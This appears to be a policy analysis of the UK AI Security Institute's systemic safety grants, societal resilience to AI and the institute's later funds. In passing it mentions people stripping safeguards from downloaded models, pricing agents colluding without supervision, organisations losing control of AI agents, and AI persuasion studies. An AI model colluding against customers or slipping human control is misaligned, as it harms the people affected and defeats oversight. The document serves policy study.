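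A government that could afford only one defence might choose differently under AISI's definition than under the existential-risk argument. AISI's definition gives a reason to buy a backup generator for a remote town, which would prevent the hardship a blackout is sure to cause but have no effect on relations with the neighbouring country. The existential-risk argument gives a reason to buy equipment that records exactly who broke into the network, which might not shorten the blackout but could prevent a war over a false accusation.

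The longer argument is also easier to attack, because every step has to be right. The forum post includes the objection that if even nuclear weapons pose little existential risk, a third world war would pose little too. In that case, better security would help humanity survive only where it protected particular dangerous models. AISI's case for protecting a grid doesn't depend on any of this, because a winter blackout is bad enough even if it doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

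### Where the awards fall

Hendrycks and colleagues described their list for external safety as incomplete. They suggested that it could include tools to help regulators audit the AI industry, and that ML for cooperation might become a research area. AISI's call asked for automated detection of cyber threats and for research on how AI agents interact. In principle, a project could easily have fit both the list and the call.

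Few of the twenty winning projects clearly fit the 2021 idea. Judging by their titles, none is about cyberdefence or forecasting for governments. AEGIS, the guide for investment strategies, may well involve forecasts, but of markets. AISI had invited proposals for defensive uses of AI, so the lack of a cyberdefence project can't be due to its definition of systemic AI safety.

The grants match the academic idea most closely on cooperation, which the 2021 paper had barely mentioned. The projects on cooperative agents at King's, games at Edinburgh and telecom networks at Leeds all study how AI agents behave towards one another. Still, the two groups could interpret the results differently. When two shops' pricing agents keep prices high together, the shops benefit from cooperation that their customers would call collusion. Someone who hoped that AI agents would one day restrain a dangerous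 one might be encouraged that they can keep an agreement without supervision, while AISI would see the same result as a warning.

Two other projects each partly match the 2021 idea. The Oxford and Montreal dataset for judging whether websites are credible uses ML to improve what people believe, which is close to improving decision making, but its users would be the public and AI agents rather than political leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues had also identified a need for secure computers on which to run private models. C3Infer meets that need, but without applying ML.

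Like Hendrycks and colleagues, the Turing researchers studying disinformation after attacks were worried about decisions made in a crisis. But the response plan they proposed needs no ML, and a minister can understand the reasons for its recommendations.

Some awards would have come under other headings in the 2021 agenda. Protecting computer-using agents from malicious instructions is a robustness problem. The Parity Model clearly resembles a proposal under alignment, where Hendrycks and colleagues suggest models that can tell clear-cut cases from morally contentious ones. Most of the projects on workplaces, professions and public services have no counterpart in the agenda. Training union members to recognise the risks of AI at work, for example, fits AISI's definition very well but would be out of place on a list of problems for ML researchers.

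### Did AISI take the idea from the paper?

There is no direct evidence that the grants programme drew on the 2021 paper. The launch post has eight references, on sociotechnical research, system safety, AI agents, defensive uses of AI and society's adaptation to AI, and the 2021 paper isn't among them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't cite it in the document of sample topics either. The oldest of the eight references dates from 2022, so AISI may simply have preferred recent work.

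However, Shahar Avin, who helped to lead the grants programme, co-wrote two works cited in the 2021 paper. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2021 paper, also co-wrote one of them, a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Avin could therefore easily have known about the agenda, but this doesn't show that he borrowed from it, and as far as anyone outside can tell, he did not write AISI's definition alone.

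Most of the resemblance more likely comes from a shared source. Hendrycks and colleagues drew on the safety engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants, and on studies of organisations that run hazardous systems with few accidents. In the forum post, Hendrycks cites Nancy Leveson's warning against studying a system's parts separately and assuming that they will behave the same way together. AISI reached Leveson's ideas through Dobbe. Anyone who starts from that tradition is likely to look beyond the model eventually, and "systemic" is an obvious word to describe what they find.

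## Does making society more resilient reduce the risks from AI?

Making society more resilient can probably reduce some of the risks from AI, especially those from criminals and unreliable systems, but researchers have hardly begun to test how well it works. The most developed argument for trying is in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which the AI Security Institute cited when it launched the grants. The paper argues that controls on AI models will become less effective as the technology spreads, so society must also find ways to limit the damage that a widely available model can do.

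Bernardi and colleagues compare the two approaches to the two halves of climate policy. Cutting emissions tackles the cause of climate change, while adaptation, such as building sea walls, reduces the harm from the warming that still happens. By one OECD estimate, 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues think that work on the most advanced AI has concentrated too much on the equivalent of cutting emissions. They want adaptation to complement controls on models, not replace them.

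### Why controls weaken as AI spreads

The cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. By one estimate, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government can monitor a handful of large companies, but Bernardi and colleagues think supervising ever smaller developers would be neither practical nor desirable.

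Safeguards also fail in ways that no single government can prevent. Some developers release models without them, and a small team that can download a model can often remove them cheaply. Models sometimes leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began offering it to researchers. Even safeguards that work can hinder legitimate users, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses with a terrorist may also refuse a medical student.

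Figures from 2026 support much of this argument. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), which sets out research priorities agreed by contributors from 13 countries, put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

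Under the second estimate, if a company releases a closed model with a new hacking ability in January, criminals could have an open model with a similar ability between April and the following January. The Singapore contributors say many people expect this to happen with the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, and to disrupt cyber security within months.

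The same figures show that controls can still achieve a delay of several months, which is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a few companies still reach each new level of capability first, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls on the most advanced models at any given time may remain feasible.

Some safeguards also keep working after a model is released. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective than defences added afterwards at preventing people from retraining a model for harm, though it may also remove useful abilities. The argument for adaptation therefore requires only that controls eventually fail for some models and some users.

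### Where society can step in

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to a harmful result into five steps. Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The table adds some details to the example.

| Step | What happens | What society can do just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes convincing emails | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
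| Diffusion | The model becomes available to criminals | Release it in stages, cut off customers who break the rules |
| Use | A criminal has it write emails to the manufacturer's staff | **Avoid:** make staff contact details hard to find, punish offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal gets into secret files | **Defend:** train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a colleague's approval to open the files |
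| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | **Remedy:** keep false documents among the real ones |

The first two rows are controls on models, and the last three are adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking the capability and its spread as given. Punishment counts as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of it deters people.

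An intervention can help even at a late stage. The false documents are useful after the model has written the email, the employee has believed it and the thief has taken the files, because a buyer who knows that some of the designs are wrong can't safely build any of them.

The same steps can also apply to harm that nobody intends. If institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI, regulators could avoid the problem by restricting automation until a system has been shown to work, as they do with new medicines. Auditors could defend against it by checking high-stakes decisions before they take effect. The remedy would be to remove a harmful system from its role. Bernardi and colleagues offer such lists to help with brainstorming and don't claim that any particular measure works.

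They reserve the word "resilience" for society's capacity to keep adapting through a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and then carrying them out and measuring the results. A hospital that bought a good email filter in 2024 has adapted to that year's phishing, but it is resilient only if somebody checks the filter against what newer models can write and has the authority to replace it.

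The first phase of AISI's grants mostly paid for the first two steps. The third step is often the slowest. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Hendrycks and colleagues compared layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the use of such defences in nuclear reactors, aviation and computer networks. How well the layers protect depends heavily on whether the same threat can get through all of them.

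In an example with invented numbers, criminals try 1,000 times in a year to trick a hospital's finance office into paying a false invoice, and each time they ask an AI model to write the email. For simplicity, every attempt succeeds unless something stops it. The model's safeguard blocks 90% of the requests. The hospital also requires staff to telephone a supplier before paying into a new account, which on its own would stop 80% of the frauds.

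If the safeguard and the telephone rule fail independently, the rule stops 80 of the 100 attempts that the safeguard lets through, and the hospital loses money on the other 20.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attempts come from a skilled gang that can get round the safeguard and fake a supplier's voice on the telephone. The safeguard stops the other 900 attempts. The telephone rule would still fail 200 times in 1,000, but those failures now include all 100 of the gang's attempts. Each defence is as reliable as before when measured alone, but the hospital loses money 100 times instead of 20.

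| Defences | Successful frauds per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Telephone rule only | 200 |
| Model safeguard only | 100 |
| Both, failing independently | 20 |
| Both, failing against the same gang | 100 |

In the last case the telephone rule adds nothing, because the safeguard has already stopped every fraud the rule could stop. The hospital would do better with a defence that fails for a different reason. For example, a three-day delay on payments to new accounts would give the real supplier time to notice a problem, however convincing the voice was.

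In this example, social defences also become more valuable as AI spreads. If all the criminals switch to an open-weight model with no safeguard, 1,000 attempts reach the hospital and the telephone rule stops 800 of them. It stopped 80 when the safeguard was working independently, and none when both failed against the gang. A hospital that judged the rule by its record while the safeguard held might scrap the rule just before it was most needed.

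### What the evidence supports

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyber attacks are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. The report found little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against risks from AI.

Their examples come from experience with threats that didn't involve AI. Against a biological attack, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA to make the attack less likely, contact tracing to limit it, vaccine stockpiles to help people recover, and stronger international rules to reduce the danger next time. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that measures like these reduce vulnerability and speed up recovery.

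How well this experience carries over probably depends on what AI changes. A hospital can restore its records from an offline backup whether a person or a model wrote the virus that destroyed them, so past evidence about backups is a good guide. But a security team that can investigate ten suspicious events a day may be overwhelmed if AI lets attackers cause a thousand, so past evidence about how well such teams cope could be badly misleading.

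Tests of one sector can also miss failures that begin in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened relatively quickly, but flights were delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. A study of the airports alone would have made them look more resilient than they were. AISI's call covered ten sectors, so its projects could easily miss such failures unless somebody combines their results.

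AI can strengthen defences too. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in software, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one. But such tools can also help attackers, and not only in software. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Some research meant to build resilience could therefore make society less safe.

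#### A fourth pillar in Singapore

The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, had three main parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues added a fourth part, societal resilience. They say the growing number of incidents from misuse and malfunction shows that prevention isn't enough by itself. The new part covers monitoring how AI spreads, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents.

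This shows that many experts now want more research on resilience, but it isn't evidence that resilience works. The incidents also support resilience less clearly than they seem to. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that some persisted because the market gave companies too little reason to act. For instance, they note that some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards against people using AI to make fake nude images of others. For harms like that, making companies use existing safeguards may achieve more than teaching the public to cope.

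#### Gradual harms

Layered defences seem to help least with gradual changes. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said they are not generally sufficient for complex systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote more cautiously that layered defences "may play less of a role" for such risks.

AISI's programme also covered gradual changes, which may involve no single failure that can be blocked. Resilience to them has to resemble ordinary social policy more closely. Bengio and colleagues suggest tracking which occupations are at risk, supporting and retraining people who lose their jobs, and making lifelong learning easier. A government can test whether a retraining scheme gets people back into work without first working out how much of their unemployment AI caused.

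### Who bears the cost?

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) raise the possible objection that talk of resilience may suggest AI is bound to arrive in its present form and everyone else must adjust. They also worry that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. In the invented example, the hospital, not the company whose model wrote the emails, pays for staff to telephone suppliers.

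Economic incentives strengthen the objection. Bengio and colleagues note that developers currently bear only some of the potential costs of the risks they create. The benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each organisation has reason to spend too little on it. If governments fund it instead, taxpayers pay for the side effects of a private product, as they did with AISI's grants.

The usual reply is that society can build resilience and still make developers pay. Legal liability would make a company pay for some of the damage its model causes, and insurance would make it pay for that risk in advance. Voluntary funding has also grown. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for societal resilience, and the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. But donors can choose which problems to fund and stop when they wish, so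 the reply is convincing only where a law or contract requires the company to pay.

#### What one company's documents show

Simons and colleagues answer the objection differently, by asking what companies themselves contribute. They adapted the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which Milan Gandhi and colleagues designed to measure how well a society could withstand risks from advanced AI. Gandhi and colleagues tried it out on Australia. In the original method, assessors first define an outcome, such as resilience to a certain kind of shock. They then identify the capacities that should affect that outcome and choose a measurable proxy for each.

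Simons and colleagues drew up 16 indicators for companies that supply AI agents, based mostly on recommendations from a research centre at UC Berkeley:

- Four concern **vulnerability**, such as how widely a company's agents are used and how much they may do without permission.
- Four concern **coping**, such as whether users can stop an agent and review what it did.
- Eight concern **adapting**, such as outside testing and public reports of incidents. Two of these eight cover changes that could transform society's defences, including AI tools for cyber security.

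They tried the method on Microsoft, partly because it publishes so much about AI governance that any gaps would be informative. They searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords, read the results by hand and kept 142 excerpts that matched an indicator.

The documents were strongest on resilience measures that also help sell products, and covered in detail verifiable identities for agents, tests of what agents can do and the use of AI for defence. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money or embarrass it, such as firm limits on what it would release, emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed and disclosure of incidents. Microsoft's guidance also left much of the responsibility for safe use to its customers, as one would expect if the objection were right.

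Counting keywords alone would have been misleading. The indicator for risk thresholds had the most matches, at 25, but a model that Microsoft rated a critical risk would face further review instead of a ban. Another 15 matches concerned putting errors right, but the documents generally used "remediation" to mean fixing a security problem rather than compensating people.

Simons and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Public documents show only what a company says it does, and one company can't represent an industry. Nobody has yet checked whether a second reader would sort the excerpts the same way. That check seems necessary, because they write in the discussion that Microsoft's documents do not cover rapid intervention, but their table lists runtime checks that stop an agent's risky actions. It is also unknown whether companies that do well on these indicators have fewer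 or less serious incidents.

### Can anyone measure resilience?

The Microsoft study illustrates a more general difficulty with measurement. Simons and colleagues say that narrow indicators miss useful work described in different words, while broad ones lead readers to disagree about what counts. Measurement is even harder for a whole society, because a country that goes five years without a serious AI-enabled attack may have excellent defences, or nobody may have tried to attack it.

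Bernardi and colleagues add that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and hard to trace, unlike the link between smoking and disease. They want governments to require incident reports. This would help, although a country with good reporting will at first look less safe than one that records nothing.

A partial answer is to measure particular defences instead of looking for one number. A hospital can send its own staff false invoices, count how many they pay, then change the rules and repeat the test. A city can time a practice restart of its power grid. Such tests don't add up to a score for national resilience, but a manager can use them to find out whether one procedure works better than another. They also suit small research teams, which is an argument for grants like AISI's.

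### Is the field too broad for small grants?

The programme may be too small for the range of subjects it covers, although none of the works discussed here makes this objection. AISI offered about £4 million for research on ten sectors and five problems that cut across them. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, more than 6,000 times as much. Twenty teams that study subjects as different as wearables, judges, telecom networks and trade unions may also learn little from one another.

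Much of the money in AI buys expensive computers, which a study of payment rules in a hospital doesn't need, so the gap in spending is less damning than it looks. Bernardi and colleagues' framework would let teams in different sectors compare their work. Teams working on photographs and on disinformation, for example, could each state which step on the path to harm they want to interrupt and how they would know they had succeeded.

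The objection that the grants are too broad is harder to dismiss. A field usually needs some shared methods so that one team can build on or correct another's results, and grouping projects under a common label doesn't create those methods. AISI might have done more to build a field by awarding twenty grants on a single problem, such as how much people should rely on AI advice, but it would then have learned nothing about the other problems on its list.

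### Harms that leave no time to recover

Resilience improves through experience, but some disasters may not allow a second attempt. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage could become permanent if nobody stops it early. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues similarly note that building systems that can withstand disruption benefits from repeated attempts, but that there are few chances to make them.

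Recovery is only one part of resilience. Screening DNA orders can prevent an attack if the attacker needs to place an order and the supplier takes part. Bernardi and colleagues also propose releasing advanced models in stages and giving defenders early access to the best ones. This would give defenders a head start of months if leading models can find and repair flaws before open models can exploit them.

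That may be long enough for some organisations but not others. A software company might repair a flaw in days, but a water company with 20-year-old control equipment could need years to replace it. The Singapore contributors want researchers to treat today's cyber threats as practice for worse ones, which makes sense as long as future threats resemble current ones.

The reply is weakest for the loss of human control over AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from important positions, much as competition authorities break up harmful companies. This assumes that the agencies still have the power to do so and don't depend on those systems themselves. For harms of this kind, preventing the first failure matters far more than planning for what follows, so resilience cannot replace controls on models.

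### Safety research and faster adoption

The UK government hoped the research would help speed up the adoption of AI. That aim could give it a reason to fund reassuring studies, or to cite the existence of a safety programme as grounds for trust whatever the programme finds. No critic quoted here makes this criticism of AISI. Simons and colleagues come closest, observing that technology companies have used the language of resilience to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation.

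The government has some grounds for linking resilience to adoption. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a society with better defences can let people use AI more freely, since it doesn't have to restrict a useful ability to prevent its misuse. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe worries about reliability and security as one of the main obstacles to the use of AI agents.

Grant holders had to try to share their findings, so unfavourable ones would be hard to hide. But AISI didn't require any public body to act on them. Suppose a study found that doctors soon stop checking the notes that AI drafts for them. The research would have earned some trust if the health service then changed how it introduced the software, but the objection would be justified if the service went ahead as planned and mentioned the study in a press release.

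## What became of the programme and its promised second phase?

AISI does not appear to have opened the second phase of the grants. There is no known official statement that it launched the phase, merged it into another fund or cancelled it, and it is unclear what happened to the remaining £4.5 million. Meanwhile, the institute changed its name, started two other funds and expanded its own research on how society copes with AI.

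### The missing second phase

The UK government firmly promised funding for further phases but gave few other details. In October 2024, it said the rest of the £8.5 million would become available "in due course" as those phases opened. AISI told applicants it expected the results of phase 1 to help guide its choices in phase 2. It said only that more information on how to apply for phase 2 would come later.

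The second phase does not seem to have happened. When AISI named the twenty winners in April 2025, it described their next twelve months and did not mention larger grants to follow. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page showed a closed application window, the twenty projects under way and no second call. The page may have been out of date, since it still invited people to a webinar on 12 June. However, AISI's list of posts about its work as an organisation, which runs to February 2026, also includes none on a second phase.

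There is one faint sign that AISI had not given up on phase 2. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (August 2025) includes a question about unsuccessful applicants to the "Systemic Safety Phase 1 programme". If AISI had dropped phase 2, it would have had little reason to keep numbering phase 1, though the label may simply have remained in use.

The lack of news about phase 2 during 2025 doesn't prove much. Phase 2 was supposed to build on the results of phase 1, and at least one phase 1 grant ran until the end of March 2026, so AISI could hardly have chosen the larger phase 2 projects before then. This explanation is much less convincing by October 2026.

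It is unclear what happened to the unspent £4.5 million. It may have gone into the Challenge Fund, which the government announced in March 2025, since that fund was worth £5 million, had the same ceiling of £200,000 per project and covered some of the same topics. However, the government called it "fresh funding", and no official source links it to the unspent money. A parliamentary answer or the department's spending records might show where the money went.

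### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, nine days after the first grants were due to start, Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and its tasks would include finding ways to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

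The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, in a letter that his department would deal with both subjects instead. It would do so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. As he described them, neither scheme has much to do with freedom of speech.

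The official accounts leave it unclear how much changed. Kyle said in the press notice that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Adam Beaumont, who became director later that year, described a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Both descriptions could be true of different parts of the institute. The model testers had been working on weapons and hacking all along, so the new name changed little for them. The systemic grants covered schools, courts and the labour market, so a narrower remit put them at greater risk.

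Bias and security are also hard to separate in practice. A British version of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, with its false accusations of fraud, would clearly fall under systemic safety as AISI defined it in 2024, but under Kyle's division of labour it could be treated as a bias problem for someone else to handle.

Kyle defended the change by writing that it matched what the public expects of such an institute, though he cited no evidence. A better defence is that a small organisation can't be expert in everything, and that moving a subject to another team doesn't mean neglecting it. This defence holds only if the other team has the staff and authority to investigate a case like the Dutch one.

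Much of systemic safety survived. AISI's May 2025 research agenda still included societal resilience and human influence, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. AISI describes societal resilience as the question of how to make society more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI, which is close to its 2024 definition of systemic safety. Attacks on energy, finance and communications fit easily under "security", while teaching methods and the retraining of workers fit less well. But AISI's remit is wider than its name. Beaumont, for example, lists AI's effect on economic activity among the subjects of a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

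Gradual harms can also count as security risks. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, the former AISI official Peter Wallich argues that small gaps look harmless until they add up. As organisations build AI into more of their processes, they could gradually lose track of what it is doing and then lose control of it. This risk is closer to the over-reliance AISI described in 2024 than to terrorists using chatbots.

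### Two later funds

AISI has run two further grant programmes since the systemic grants. Both gave some room to systemic work, but neither was mainly for it.

| | Systemic grants, phase 1 | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total | £4 million | £5 million | £27 million |
| Grant per project | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
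| Projects | 20 | No list of awards found | 60 |
| Who could lead | UK universities, businesses, charities and public bodies | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Universities, non-profits and some businesses worldwide |
| Place of systemic work | The whole purpose | One of four priorities | Marginal |

#### The Challenge Fund

The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* gives a familiar reason for the money, the risk of "systemic disruptions" in critical sectors. But UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists four priorities, and only one is resilience in systems and infrastructure. The others are safeguards against misuse, ways to control AI systems, and alignment, which are mostly about the model. If AISI had split the £5 million equally among the four, resilience would have received £1.25 million, less than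 a third of what phase 1 cost.

The share of grants that went to systemic work is unknown without a list of awards. At least one clearly did, since the fund paid for Full Fact's study of which AI fakes could do harm.

AISI also chose projects differently. For the systemic grants, outside reviewers had shortlisted finished proposals. Applicants to the Challenge Fund sent a short expression of interest, and those who got through wrote the full proposal with help from an AISI researcher. This probably produced projects that AISI could use more directly, but it also made the fund less likely to find ideas that AISI's own researchers would never have thought of. Finding such ideas had been one purpose of the systemic grants.

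#### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project's £27 million is more than three times the budget once announced for both phases of the systemic grants. If all of it went to the first 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 reached the final stage. About 7.5% of applications won a grant, almost the same share as in the systemic programme.

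The two totals aren't directly comparable because the British government provided only part of the £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million and lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers, along with charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia. So AI companies are paying for some safety research, though this kind of research also makes their own products more reliable.

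Most of this research would have been out of scope for a systemic grant. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. Their alternative follows a known probability distribution, which could make the result easier to predict and steer.

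Another project comes closer to AISI's old definition. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives and information to design institutions and "rules of the game" around deployed AI. They are also studying what an AI system should remember or forget. Unlike a person, an AI agent negotiating a deal can be made to forget an earlier offer, so rules that would never work between people might work between agents. The systemic projects on interacting agents raised the same kind of question.

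The Alignment Project's second round also did not go ahead as planned. In February 2026, both AISI and the government said that it would open that summer. In this case, AISI did tell researchers that its plans had changed. It later wrote on the project's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It also wrote that it had awarded over £27 million in the first round, so the money may have run out.

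The Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), about six months before the earliest phase 1 grants were due to end. A team that finished in spring 2026 with a remedy ready to test could not apply there. The Alignment Project was also closed, and it mostly covered other subjects.

### Research inside AISI

AISI now does more of this work itself. It set up a Societal Resilience Team to monitor how people use frontier AI in different settings and to assess the risks for the government. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advertisement shows that it was also recruiting for a Societal Impacts team in June 2026. It is unclear whether that is a second team or the first under a new name.

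AISI's first paper in the journal *Science* was a study of AI persuasion on a scale that no seed grant could have matched. Beaumont reports that the researchers explored what makes AI more or less persuasive, and that more than 76,000 people took part. Paying each participant £2 would have cost about £152,000, three-quarters of the largest systemic grant.

Samples that large matter because the effects may be small. Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 30 points. An experiment with two groups of 1,000 can measure the difference between them to within about 2.6 points. With two groups of 38,000, the margin falls to about 0.4. Only the larger experiment could reliably detect a one-point shift, which could still matter in a close election if millions of voters used the same chatbot. This is plausible, since the AI Security Institute's *Frontier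 AI Trends Report* describes people increasingly using AI to research political issues and AI becoming more persuasive.

Other work takes up problems from the 2024 call. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute published a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, meaning software that lets an agent do something such as send an email or make a payment. The institute described the study as a method for monitoring the tasks that agents perform. If tools for moving money suddenly became common, a financial regulator could prepare before the first serious incident. A count of tools alone would not show how often agents use them or how often they go wrong.

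Five days later, AISI shared work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. This fills at least part of the gap in cyber defence that the twenty projects left. Beaumont also describes exercises to help departments coordinate faster in a crisis, which is close to what the Turing team recommended for disinformation.

An in-house team has clear advantages over grant holders because it can test models before release and take its results straight to ministers. But it still needs hospitals, employers and unions to give it access. The WAIS project at Queen Mary involved union leaders from the start, and a government team might find it harder to win that kind of trust.

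### The promised law

The government had planned to place duties on AI developers through legislation, while the grants helped everyone else to prepare. When it opened the grants in October 2024, it repeated a promise of "highly-targeted legislation" for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Computer Weekly traced the promise to the Labour Party's election manifesto.

Two years later, there is no sign of the bill. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no legislation on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a bill would go well beyond the original promise and might also cover discrimination, which AISI's new remit leaves to others.

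AISI has done a lot without a law. Beaumont says it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and that developers keep cooperating because its tests are rigorous. The government has also signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. But the law might have made cooperation compulsory. Without it, a developer that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to withhold its next model from testing.
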